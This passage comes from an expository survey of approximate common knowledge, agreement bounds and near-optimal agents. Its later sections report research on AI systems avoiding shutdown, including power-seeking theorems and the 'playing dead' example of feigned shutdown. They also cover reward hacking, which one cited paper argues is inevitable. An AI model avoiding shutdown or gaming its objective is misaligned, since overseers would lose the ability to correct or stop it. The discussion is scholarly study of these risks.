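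Weinstein and Yildiz build such beliefs from the bottom up. Suppose action a is a player's only best reply to some belief about the payoffs and the opponent's action. For each opposing action b in that belief, they substitute an opponent who is certain that the payoffs make b strictly best. The player's beliefs about the payoffs stay the same, but a is now the only rational choice. They then repeat the construction one level higher.

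This undermines equilibrium refinements, the rules that theorists use to choose among several equilibria. One such rule selects the equilibrium that is best for everyone, which at θ = 0.4 is the joint attack. But a researcher can check only finitely many levels of belief, so the players might really be in a situation where waiting is the only rationalizable action. Weinstein and Yildiz show that a refinement's prediction is robust only if it holds for every rationalizable strategy, in which case the refinement wasn't needed. (If only one action is rationalizable to begin with, small changes in beliefs don't affect it.)

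Weinstein and Yildiz prove a counterpart for infinitely repeated games in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*. For any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what that player could guarantee alone, some slight change in beliefs makes those payoffs the only rationalizable ones. Wang (2026) works out when a structure theorem holds in games where players move over time, in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*.

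The theorem relaxes essentially every common-knowledge assumption about payoffs, which *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty* (Penta, 2013) argues is an unnecessarily demanding test in many settings. The theorem also assumes that players can reason about each other through any number of levels. *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté* (Heifetz and Kets, 2018) drops that assumption and finds that robust refinements then exist. In one class of models, every strict equilibrium, meaning one in which each player would do worse by switching alone, is robust. In these models, a departure from perfect rationality makes the standard predictions more stable.

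### Common p-belief

Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a different relaxation of common knowledge in 1989. A fact is common 0.99-belief if each person is at least 99% sure of it, at least 99% sure that all of them are that sure, and so on at every level. Common p-belief is the same with any probability p in place of 0.99. Suppose that whenever an event F happens, everyone assigns a probability of at least p to F and at least p to the fact. Then the fact is common p-belief whenever F happens.

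Suppose a loudspeaker announces that θ is 0.4, and each player independently has a 1% chance of missing the announcement. If both hear it, each is 99% sure that the other did, so θ = 0.4 is common 0.99-belief. Attacking is then worth 0.99 × 0.4 − 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.39 to each player. One unreliable announcement can therefore make attacking worthwhile, which 100 confirmations could not. As the chance of missing the announcement shrinks to zero, behaviour approaches what it would be under common knowledge.

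*Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris 1999) shows that when players have information like that in the email game, the relevant fact is never common p-belief for any p of 1/2 or more. It also proves that if a player needs confidence q that the other will attack before attacking, there is an equilibrium in which both attack whenever it is common q-belief that the payoffs make a joint attack worthwhile. So with θ = 0.4, common 0.6-belief is enough.

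Extra information can therefore hurt the players. Suppose θ is 0.4 with probability 0.99 and −0.4 otherwise, and nobody learns anything more. It is then common 0.99-belief that θ is 0.4, and a joint attack is an equilibrium worth 0.392 to each player. If we show Nora the value of θ and bring back the emails, the five-step argument applies again. If Omar receives no email, he thinks there is a 50.25% chance that θ is −0.4, which is enough to make him wait, and nobody ever attacks.

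The exact definition matters too. Morris compares common p-belief with iterated p-belief, which requires Nora to p-believe the fact, Nora to p-believe that Omar p-believes it, and so on, one person at a time. The two are the same when p = 1, but when p is below 1, each statement about what *both* players believe combines two doubts, and these can add up over many levels. Morris shows that a fact can be iterated 0.999-belief with probability 99.9% and yet never be common 0.501-belief. His example with these figures has about 5 × 10¹³²¹³ states. With n states, iterated p-belief implies common belief at level 1 − 2ⁿ(1 − p), so with five states, iterated 0.999-belief implies common 0.968-belief.

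### When the payoffs are almost certainly right

An equilibrium may not survive when the payoffs are very likely, but not certain, to be the ones in the model. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, call an equilibrium robust if every game whose payoffs almost always match the original has an equilibrium with nearly the same behaviour. They found that many games with strict equilibria have no robust equilibrium. However, if a game has only one correlated equilibrium, as Matching Pennies does, that equilibrium is robust. Correlated equilibrium generalizes Nash equilibrium by letting players act on related signals.

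Another sufficient condition generalizes risk dominance. In the attack game, the risk-dominant action is the better one for a player who thinks the other player is equally likely to attack or wait. That action is to attack if θ is above 0.5 and to wait if θ is below 0.5.

We can calculate an error bound for the attack game from a result of Kajii and Morris that Morris reports. Suppose each player knows their own payoffs, and with probability at least 1 − ε both players' payoffs are those of the original game. If θ is above 0.5, there is an equilibrium in which the probability that both attack is at least 1 − εθ/(2θ − 1).

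| θ | Confidence needed to attack | Guaranteed probability of a joint attack | With ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 − 1.125ε | 0.989 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 − 3ε | 0.97 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 1 − 25.5ε | 0.745 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | none | none |

The result is smooth for each θ above 0.5, but the bound gets worse without limit as θ approaches 0.5.

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme found the same dividing line in 1993, in an example that Weinstein and Yildiz retell. Each player sees θ with a small independent error. However small the error, players attack if they see a value above 0.5 and wait if they see one below it. But Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin later showed that a public forecast of θ can move the dividing line anywhere between 0 and 1, even when the players' private observations are far more accurate than the forecast.

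### Which beliefs count as close

Consider Nora and Omar after 100 emails, in the version where θ is 0.4 with probability 0.99. Whether they are close to having common knowledge depends on how we measure closeness:

- If we compare beliefs one level at a time, they are very close, because they match common knowledge for about 100 levels.
- If we look at the probability of the payoffs before anyone learns anything, they are also close, at 99%.
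- If we use common p-belief, they are far away, because p never reaches 1/2.

The email game shows a discontinuity under the first two measures of closeness to common knowledge. Under the third, its players were never close to common knowledge, so their different behaviour isn't evidence of a discontinuity.

The mirror-image game, in which everyone attacks, is close to common knowledge only by the first measure, because the prior probability that θ is 0.4 is just 1/2. Weinstein and Yildiz note that this explains why they disagree with Kajii and Morris, who require the prior probabilities to be similar. Under that requirement, a nearby game can force players to wait at θ = 0.4, but none can force them to attack.

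Monderer and Samet, and later Eddie Dekel, Drew Fudenberg and Stephen Morris, studied "strategic topologies", which count beliefs as close only if they lead to similar behaviour. Continuity then holds by definition, and the substantive question is how precisely one must know people's beliefs to predict what they will do. Weinstein and Yildiz defend the level-by-level measure because it reflects what an observer could learn. Both positions are reasonable, but a designer who wants to know what kind of communication would let players coordinate needs the strategic measure. By that measure, adding more confirmations does not achieve what a public announcement does.

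### Cooperation in a game with a known end

Common knowledge also matters in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs are the same as in the program games: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector and 0 for the cooperator. But here the players can't read each other's code, and they play exactly 100 rounds.

In a pure-strategy equilibrium, nobody cooperates. If anyone did, whoever cooperated last could gain 1 by defecting in that round instead, and would lose nothing later because both players defect from then on anyway. Mixed strategies don't produce cooperation either, so the only Nash outcome is defection in all 100 rounds.

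Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for the rest of the game. The best deviation is to defect in round 100, which gains 1 in total. Defecting in round 99 instead gains 1 in that round but loses 1 in the next. A gain of 1 over 100 rounds averages 0.01 per round, so cooperation throughout is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.01 per round. Players who forgo this extra half a per cent earn twice as much as exactly rational players. The economist Roy Radner used this idea in 1980 to explain collusion between firms that compete for a long but finite time.

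In a game of T rounds, the ε required for cooperation is 1/T per round. Any positive ε therefore allows cooperation if the game is long enough, but for any given length, a small enough ε rules it out. If we instead measure the gain over the whole game, the required ε is 1 regardless of length, and with a smaller ε, pure strategies lead only to defection.

Much smaller errors are enough if players can cooperate by degrees. *Cooperation for pennies* (Conlon 1996) shows that in such "smooth" games, a very small ε supports full cooperation until very near the end, and that behaviour hardly depends on how small ε is. Suppose each player chooses a contribution x between 0 and 1 in every round, which lowers their own payoff by x² and raises the other player's by 2x. If either contributes less than planned, both contribute nothing afterwards. Players who tolerate a total loss of ε will contribute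 √ε in the last round. The prospect of losing a contribution of x in one round supports a larger contribution, √(2x), in the round before.

If ε is one millionth, contributions can be 1 until the last four rounds, when they fall to 0.77, 0.30, 0.04 and then 0.001. Making ε a million times smaller removes only one more round of full cooperation, but if ε is exactly zero, nobody ever contributes.

In *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982), David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson kept the players exactly rational but dropped the assumption that they are certain of each other's rationality. Suppose each player thinks there is a probability δ that the other is a committed reciprocator, who cooperates until their opponent defects and then always defects. Could rational players still defect in every round?

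A player could test the opponent by cooperating in round 1. If the opponent is rational and defects, the player loses 1. If the opponent is a reciprocator, the player can cooperate in every round but the last and earn 201, compared with 102 from always defecting. With δ = 2%, the expected gain is 0.02 × 99 = 1.98 and the expected loss is 0.98, so constant defection is no longer an equilibrium. In general, the test is worthwhile once the number of rounds exceeds 1/δ. Rational players then have a reason to imitate reciprocators. Kreps and his co-authors proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on δ but not on the length of the game.

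*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993) reports experiments that varied whether subjects could build a reputation and how likely they thought it was that their opponent was irrational or altruistic. The subjects' responses strongly supported the explanation that players cooperate to build a reputation. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds can also make cooperation possible.

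### Why agreement degrades smoothly

Aumann's agreement theorem also assumes common knowledge, but it holds up much better. If two people have the same prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Monderer and Samet showed that if the current probabilities are only common p-belief, they can differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, halved this bound to 1 − p, so with p = 0.99 the probabilities can differ by at most one percentage point.

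Neeman's proof is short:

1. Common p-belief gives us two events, F₁ and F₂, one for each person. Person 1's probability for the event in question, X, is r₁ throughout F₁, and person 2's is r₂ throughout F₂. The overlap of F₁ and F₂ makes up at least a share p of each.
2. Let m be the probability of X within the overlap. Then r₁ is an average in which m has a weight of at least p, and the rest is somewhere between 0 and 1. So r₁ lies between pm and pm + 1 − p.
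3. The same is true of r₂, so the two differ by at most 1 − p.

He also gives an example that attains the bound. For p = 0.9, states 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 1/11, 9/11 and 1/11. Nora can tell only whether the state is 3, and Omar only whether it is 1. In state 2, Nora is certain that the state is 1 or 2, while Omar's probability for this is 0.9. Each is also 90% sure that the state is 2, so it is common 0.9-belief that Nora's probability for "1 or 2" is 1 and Omar's is 0.9.

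Because the proof needs only a large overlap between F₁ and F₂, Morris finds that agreement requires much less than coordination does. A fact need only be *weak* common p-belief, meaning that it would be common p-belief if the players ignored some of their information. In the email game, let F₁ be the event that Nora's computer sent at least one message, and F₂ the event that Omar's received at least one. F₁ always happens when F₂ does, and F₂ happens 99% of the time when F₁ does. Suppose Nora gives tomorrow's rain a probability of r₁ whenever F₁ happens, and Omar gives it r₂ whenever F₂ happens. By Neeman's argument, r₁ and r₂ differ by at most 0.01, even though Nora and Omar can't coordinate an attack.

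A probability is an average, so an unlikely exception can change it only slightly. But a player just below the threshold for attacking waits, which can push the next player in the chain below the threshold too.

### How long it takes to agree

Aumann's theorem doesn't explain how people come to have common knowledge of each other's opinions. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two people with the same prior can, with high probability, agree to within ε about a quantity between 0 and 1 after exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) states the bound as at most order 1/(ε²δ) messages, where δ is the permitted probability of failure.

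One can see where this number comes from by letting the two people take turns to announce their exact estimates:

1. Nora announces a, her expected value for the quantity given all she knows. Omar takes this into account and updates his own estimate to b.
2. Given only Nora's announcement, the best estimate is a, so b must equal a on average. It follows that the average of b² exceeds the average of a² by exactly the average of (b − a)².
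3. If they still differ by more than ε with probability above δ, this increase is more than δε².
4. Omar now announces b, Nora updates, and the average square rises again in the same way. Since it can never exceed 1, they can continue to disagree this much for at most 1/(δε²) messages.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 2,000 messages. For ε = 0.01 it is 200,000.

Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Suppose two fair coins are flipped, Nora sees one and Omar sees the other, and they want to know whether the coins match. Both put the probability of a match at 50%, so they agree at once, although they could work out the answer by combining what they saw. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents a condition under which people who nearly agree are also nearly right. Roughly, their pieces of information must be substitutes, so that each is less useful to someone who already has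 the other. The coins fail this condition because seeing one is useless without seeing the other.

Agreeing on what to do can also be less useful than agreeing on a number. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026), agents tell each other which action they expect to be best. They may exchange arbitrarily many bits before they agree, even when a few would solve the problem. The utility of the action they agree on decays exponentially as the number of bits the problem requires increases.

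A short conversation can also require a long calculation. Aaronson gives a protocol that people with limited computing power can simulate well enough to be indistinguishable from perfect Bayesians. But according to *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, the number of calculations it requires grows faster than exponentially in 1/ε.

### Many agents, many tasks and different priors

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) drops the assumption of a common prior and treats AI alignment as an agreement problem. N agents, some human and some AI, must agree to within ε on the expected value of an objective for each of M tasks, with a total failure probability of at most δ. Each task has up to D possible states.

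In the worst case, any method needs at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, even if the agents have unlimited computing power. Nayebi also gives a method that needs at most on the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages. The first term covers the construction of a common prior, and the second covers an Aaronson-style conversation. There is a large gap between the two bounds. Tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.001 triples the lower bound but multiplies the second term of the upper bound by 10,000. For a narrower class of methods, in which each bit can shift the agents' beliefs only by a limited factor, Nayebi proves a lower bound that also grows in proportion to D.

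For agents with limited computing power, who learn about the objectives and each other's priors only by sampling, his upper bound on the time to reach agreement is exponential in D. Even two agents with a common prior, one task and ε = δ = 1/2 could need a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits. But this is an upper bound for a method that also requires the agents to appear to be perfect Bayesians, so it doesn't show that agreement must take nearly that long.

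Nayebi proves that sampling can be unavoidably slow. If two agents' priors differ by ν, this kind of sampling method may need on the order of 1/ν samples before the first message. In his example, ν is about e⁻ᴰ for D states, so 100 states would require roughly 10⁴³ samples. Agents with priors that close assign almost the same expected value to any objective between 0 and 1, so their disagreement matters only if they learn something that makes the rare state likely.

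Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective by doing something its designers didn't want, is inevitable in large state spaces. This goes further than the theorem, which concerns how hard it is to find rare disagreements and doesn't establish that a trained system will find and exploit them. He advises agreeing on a small number of objectives and concentrating oversight on the states where a mistake would be most dangerous, since uniform sampling would mostly miss them.

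## What near-optimal behaviour reveals about models, goals and power

An observer often can't inspect an agent's beliefs or goals but can measure how well it performs. Some theorems about agents draw conclusions from performance alone, for example that a capable agent must have learned how its environment works, or that an optimal agent will usually avoid shutdown. Researchers also try to infer an agent's goals from its choices. Some of these inferences hold up much better than others when the agent is only nearly optimal.

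### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that anyone who can give an agent goals and watch its first moves can estimate the environment's transition probabilities, meaning how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. They call such a set of estimates a world model. They assume that:

- The environment has finitely many states, its probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
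- The agent observes the current state and never randomizes.
- The agent accepts goals made up of subgoals to achieve in order, or of a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.
- For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They call δ the failure rate.

None of this requires the agent to have consistent preferences.

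Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, which opens with an unknown probability p and then closes again. We can estimate p as follows:

1. Give the robot an either-or goal. It can press a left button and then have the door open at most k times in 50 pushes, or press a right button and then have the door open more than k times in 50 pushes.
2. The buttons do nothing, but the robot's choice of button reveals which half of the goal it is pursuing. An optimal robot pursues the likelier half.
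3. Repeat this for every k from 0 to 50. An optimal robot switches from right to left when k reaches the median number of openings, which is within 1 of 50p.
4. Divide that number by 50.

Each push takes two subgoals and the button takes one, so these goals have a depth of 101. A robot with a failure rate of δ may pursue the less likely half if its probability is at least 1 − δ times the other's, so it may switch too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate p̂ satisfies

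|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With p = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.075. The table compares the bound with the largest possible error in this example.

| Failure rate δ | Bound at depth 101 | Largest actual error at depth 101 | Bound at depth 10,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | 0 | 0.0071 |
| 0.1 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.0075 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.022 |

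Even a robot that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate reveals p to within 0.1. For any failure rate δ below 1, the error shrinks to zero as the goals get deeper. At a fixed depth, however, the bound on the error doesn't shrink to zero as δ does, partly because 50 pushes can distinguish only a limited number of values of p.

The bound is much less informative about rare events. If the door opens one time in a thousand, the bound at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 is 0.0047, almost five times p. On these goals the robot always presses the left button, just as it would if the door never opened.

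An agent that pursues only immediate goals reveals even less. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is perfectly optimal, its choices don't let an observer put any limit on a transition probability. To get through the door on its next move, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. It makes the same choice whether two actions work with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.002 and 0.001. Longer goals let an observer compare the chance that an action succeeds with the chance that it fails, and so estimate the probability as well as rank the actions.

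They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. But the average error in the recovered model was low, and it fell as goal depth increased, at the rate the theorem predicts. In this small environment, at least, the method worked on agents that performed well only on average.

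### Agents that adapt to change

Richens and Everitt (2024) had earlier proved a similar result about causes in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Their agent makes a single decision that doesn't affect the environment, and the observer knows its utility function. The agent is told how the environment has changed and must choose a policy that achieves utility within δ of the best possible. It must do so for every change that acts on a variable without depending on other variables, and for every random mixture of such changes.

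For example, suppose a doctor earns 1 for treating an ill patient or sending a healthy one home, and 0 otherwise. An unknown share r of patients are ill. We announce that we have infected a randomly chosen share q of all patients, so the share who are ill is q + (1 − q)r. As q rises, an optimal doctor switches from sending everyone home to treating everyone when the share who are ill reaches one half. If the switch happens at q = 0.375, r must be 0.2.

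A doctor whose decisions can fall short of the best choice by up to δ can switch when the share is anywhere within δ/2 of one half. The estimate of r can then be off by about 0.8δ, or 0.008 if δ = 0.01. If we repeat the procedure after announcing that everyone has had a vaccine, and r falls to 0.05, we learn that the vaccine prevents the disease. We would miss any effect smaller than the error.

Richens and Everitt prove that for almost all environments that meet their assumptions, the error in the recovered causal model is zero when the agent's shortfall δ is zero and grows linearly while δ is small. They also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose policies with a small shortfall. The theorem's main weakness is that it requires the agent to handle a very large set of changes. They expect agents that adapt to fewer changes to reveal a less complete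 model, but they don't prove how much less.

### Objections to the world-model theorems

Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem shows only that a policy contains the information in a world model. It doesn't show whether the agent uses this information to plan, or what the agent can be said to know.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize, but only for failure rates below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that flips a fair coin to choose between the two halves of every goal can have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices reveal nothing. The bound is also looser, rising from 0.075 to about 0.12 for 50 pushes with p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1.

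Cifuentes also drops the assumption that the agent can see the state. The theorem still holds, even for an agent that observes nothing, because the goals refer to the real state of the world and have no deadline. The robot only has to think about its first move, pressing a button. After that, it can act at random until it happens to have pushed the door 50 times, and it may reach its goal without noticing. A penalty for delay might make the theorem false. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

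The either-or goals are really forecasting questions, so an agent that does well on them must be good at forecasting. This makes the theorem less surprising than the paper's title suggests. Richens and colleagues think that many other sets of goals would also reveal a world model, but it is still unknown whether these include the tasks people actually give agents.

Cifuentes shows that simpler goals can be enough for agents that don't randomize, such as "r openings in a row, or m failures in a row". For failure rates below one half, the error then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor. But these goals can be almost impossible to achieve. The chance of 50 openings in a row is about 10⁻¹⁵ when p = 0.5, and a failure rate of 0.1 requires the agent to come within 10% of that, which nobody could check by counting successes. In the original goals, by contrast, the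 likelier half always has a probability of at least one half.

### Why most goals favour staying on

In the world-model theorems, an observer can set the agent's goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues instead asked what optimal agents would do if nobody knew their goals.

Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four outcomes. In 18 of them, the highest reward goes to an outcome that requires staying on, so an optimal agent stays on in three quarters of the cases. Turner's theorem generalizes this counting argument. Roughly, if the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after a second, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the first action as favour the second.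 For agents that care enough about the distant future, this count often favours avoiding shutdown, because shutdown leaves only one possible future.

Suppose the agent is only ε-optimal and the four rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The agent has to stay on only if another outcome beats shutdown by more than ε. The probability of this is 3/4 − ε + ε⁴/4, which falls smoothly as ε grows, to 74% at ε = 0.01 and 65% at ε = 0.1. But if all four rewards are within ε of each other, an ε-optimal agent may always shut down. The theorem's claim about the rearrangements of every possible reward function therefore stops holding as soon as ε is above zero.

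In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that the agent only needs to be retargetable, not close to optimal. Retargetable means roughly that changing the agent's goal can redirect its choices towards the larger set of options. In the example, an agent that always picks the *worst* outcome also stays on in 18 of the 24 cases. Any agent whose choice depends only on the rewards, and not on which outcome has which reward, stays on in 75% of cases on average. If such an agent also shuts down by accident with the same probability η whatever its goal, the average falls only to 75% × (1 − η).

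The conclusion is much more sensitive to how the agent got its goal. The three-quarters figure is a share of possible goals, and training doesn't select goals at random. If a developer rewards an agent for shutting down on request, the agent is no longer equally likely to learn each of the 24 assignments.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to account for training. They assume that the agent learns some goal consistent with its training rewards and then faces a choice about shutdown in a new situation. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown. The question then becomes how much the training rewards reveal about the new situation. If they reveal nothing, the counting argument applies to the rewards that training leaves undetermined.

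*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) raises the possibility that agents have an aversion to seeking power, even when it would maximize their expected utility. If attraction and aversion are equally likely, agents might still choose powerful positions more often than not, but their individual choices would be harder to predict. The paper also distinguishes gaining power from taking it away from others. It doesn't claim to show that advanced AI is a catastrophic threat, since advanced AI agents might predictably have values that discourage power-seeking or make their power harmless.

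### When willingness to shut down survives small changes

In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent that shuts down will still do so after a slight change in its environment. They call an environment safe if every policy within ε of optimal reaches an inescapable shutdown state within N steps on average. They measure the distance between two environments by comparing the rewards and transitions in each state and in all the states that can follow it.

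For every safe environment, there is provably some distance within which any other environment is also safe, meaning that policies within ε/2 of optimal shut down within N + 1 steps on average. The result requires that the changed environment contain no state that closely resembles shutdown but isn't.

Without this condition, the theorem fails abruptly. Suppose the off switch sends the agent to a state where it gets almost no reward and has a one-in-a-million chance at each step of resuming normal operation. Because of discounting, this is very close to real shutdown under the distance measure, but the agent will eventually start up again. Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead" and show that it can occur however small the change to the environment.

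The failure in this example occurs because the changed environment has no route to real shutdown, not because the agent prefers to stay on. If both kinds of shutdown were available, an exactly optimal agent would prefer the one that let it resume a rewarding activity, while an ε-optimal agent might choose either.

Gunter and colleagues list other weaknesses. The permitted change may be extremely small, and an agent could resist shutdown for a while before accepting it. An environment also counts as safe if it has a small chance of shutting the agent down at every step, whatever the agent does. If that chance is one in a million, shutdown takes a million steps on average.

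The paper also studies a fixed policy, such as a language model, whose inputs in deployment differ slightly from those in testing. If small changes in input have a limited effect on the model's output, its probability of shutting down can fall only by a limited amount, which depends on how quickly it normally shuts down. For example, if the change alters the probabilities at each step by at most 0.0001, and shutdown normally takes 100 steps on average, the probability of shutdown can fall by at most 0.01. If shutdown normally takes 10,000 steps on average, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing.

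### Inferring goals from nearly rational behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning means trying to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Even exactly optimal behaviour doesn't determine the reward function, because any behaviour is optimal for an agent that values every outcome equally. According to Richens and colleagues, determining the reward function fully requires optimal behaviour from several environments.

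Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour is harder if the agent may be irrational. Suppose someone always orders tea when offered tea or coffee. She may like tea and choose well, like coffee and always choose badly, or have no preference and follow a habit. All three explanations predict the same orders. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this. They treated behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner that turns rewards into actions. For any behaviour, some absurd combinations that produce it, such as a perfectly irrational planner with the opposite reward, are almost as simple as the simplest combination that does. An observer therefore needs some further assumption about how the agent's goals relate to its behaviour.

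If an ε-optimal agent chooses tea over coffee, it can prefer coffee by at most ε, but it could prefer tea by any amount.

To estimate how strong a preference is, researchers often use the Boltzmann model, in which agents make mistakes more often when the options are close in value. If tea is worth Δ more than coffee, the model gives a probability of choosing tea of

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)),

so that Δ = ln(P/(1 − P)). Someone who chooses tea 99.9% of the time has a Δ of 6.9. Now suppose she orders the wrong drink once in a thousand times because she misreads the menu, and the observer's model doesn't allow for this. The observer will estimate Δ at about 6.9 even if its true value is 1,000. A smaller rate of misreading would raise the estimate, but for any positive rate there are preferences strong enough to make the error as large as we like.

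*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) characterizes exactly how far behaviour may depart from an assumed model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a given threshold. It concludes that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the reward. It also considers errors in a model's parameters, such as the discount factor. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.98 is indifferent between a reward now and a larger one later. An observer who assumes 0.99 will underestimate the later reward by a factor of 1.7 if it is 50 steps away, and by a factor of 160 if it is 500 steps away.

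Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan reached a more favourable conclusion in 2022. They agreed that small, carefully chosen biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but they found conditions under which the error is at most proportional to the error in the model of the agent. Roughly, the observed choices must become sharply less likely as the assumed reward moves away from the one that best explains them.

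In the tea example, this sharpness is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 50% but only 0.001 when P is 99.9%. The same small error in P therefore shifts the estimate of Δ about 250 times as much at 99.9% as at 50%. So under this model, the more reliably an agent picks the better option, the harder it is to tell how much better that option is.

One can also try to improve the model of the agent, either by adding more detail by hand or by learning the model from data, as *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that data on behaviour alone won't be enough to learn the model.

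### Which part of the agent has the preferences

Even if a model predicts every choice correctly, it may still be unclear what the agent prefers. In Aronowitz's *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, a diner slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles, but switches to the Xi'an noodles when she notices that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which she likes less than Xi'an noodles. A fixed ranking of the dishes can't explain this if she always follows it, because adding an option she doesn't choose has reversed her choice between the other two.

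In one explanation, which Aronowitz calls structural, the diner has a fixed ranking but can consult it only through noisy samples. For her, the Lanzhou noodles are a hint that the Xi'an noodles rank highly. In the other, dispositional explanation, her preferences are just her tendencies to produce such samples, with no hidden ranking behind them. Aronowitz uses the same mathematics for both explanations, so they predict the same choices.

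The two accounts disagree about how the agent is rational. On the structural account, she has consistent preferences and does her best with limited access to them, but sometimes acts against them. On the dispositional account, she always acts on her preferences, but they don't form a consistent ranking.

Aronowitz argues that we can't use the theory of ideal agents to choose between the structural and dispositional accounts. Dutch book arguments, for example, apply to an agent's choices however it arrives at them. Brain scans might count against one of the accounts, but they can't settle the matter without a theory of what it takes for a brain to represent a preference. Simplicity helps only in extreme cases, favouring the structural account for very consistent agents and the dispositional one for very erratic agents. Aronowitz suggests that progress will require new standards designed for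 imperfect agents.

How much this matters depends on how often the two accounts disagree about what would be good for the agent. If the diner picks one dish 99% of the time, both accounts support giving her that dish. If she picks it 60% of the time, and that percentage varies with the menu, someone ordering for her has to decide whether to look for a hidden ranking or respect her changing choices.

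### Why performance reveals more about models than goals

In the door experiment, the observer sets the goal and the door determines whether the robot succeeds. The only unknown is p, and a robot that is badly wrong about p will fail at some of the goals. A robot's own goals need not cause such failures. Two robots that would do opposite things if left alone can have the same accurate model of the door and follow the same instructions equally well, so testing how well they follow instructions can't tell them apart.

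To infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, an observer has to separate what the agent wants from how well it pursues those goals, and an error about one can hide an error about the other. The power-seeking theorems avoid this problem by counting goals instead of identifying one, but their predictions are only as reliable as the assumption about which goals are likely.

The more goals an agent can pursue on request, the more accurately an observer can recover its world model. But this flexibility also makes its success at any one goal weak evidence of what it would do without instructions.

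## How coherent language models are, and what the bounds then say

Researchers can test a language model's coherence by comparing its answers with each other, without knowing which are right. According to *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, any system that works by predicting the next word is certain to give incoherent probabilities and intransitive choices, so traders can exploit it with Dutch books and money pumps. Even if that is true, the loss could be a thousandth of a cent or most of the stake. To use the error bounds, we need to know how large the violations are.

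### Forecasts of related events

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models to forecast stock returns. For each of 100 combinations of a stock and a date, they showed each model 60 days of returns and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation on either side. They asked for the probability that the return would fall within each of the 14 possible combinations of one, two or three of these ranges, using a separate session for each question.

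In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to "a small fall or a small rise". The first two add up to only 0.7833. A trader who stakes a third of a dollar on each of the three events, betting on the first two and against the third, is sure to win 1.1 cents.

The average sure loss per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could account for at most 0.005 cents.

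The sure loss equals the largest change to any single probability needed to reach coherence, so these averages can be used directly in the earlier bounds. Andrews and Sarkar report only the first row of this table. The other rows are new calculations for a stock and date for which the model's sure loss equals its average.

| | GPT-OSS-120B | Mistral Small 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sure loss per $1 staked | $0.002 | $0.199 |
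| Largest correction to any of the 14 probabilities | 0.002 | 0.199 |
| Largest error in P(large fall \| fall), if P(fall) = 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.80 |
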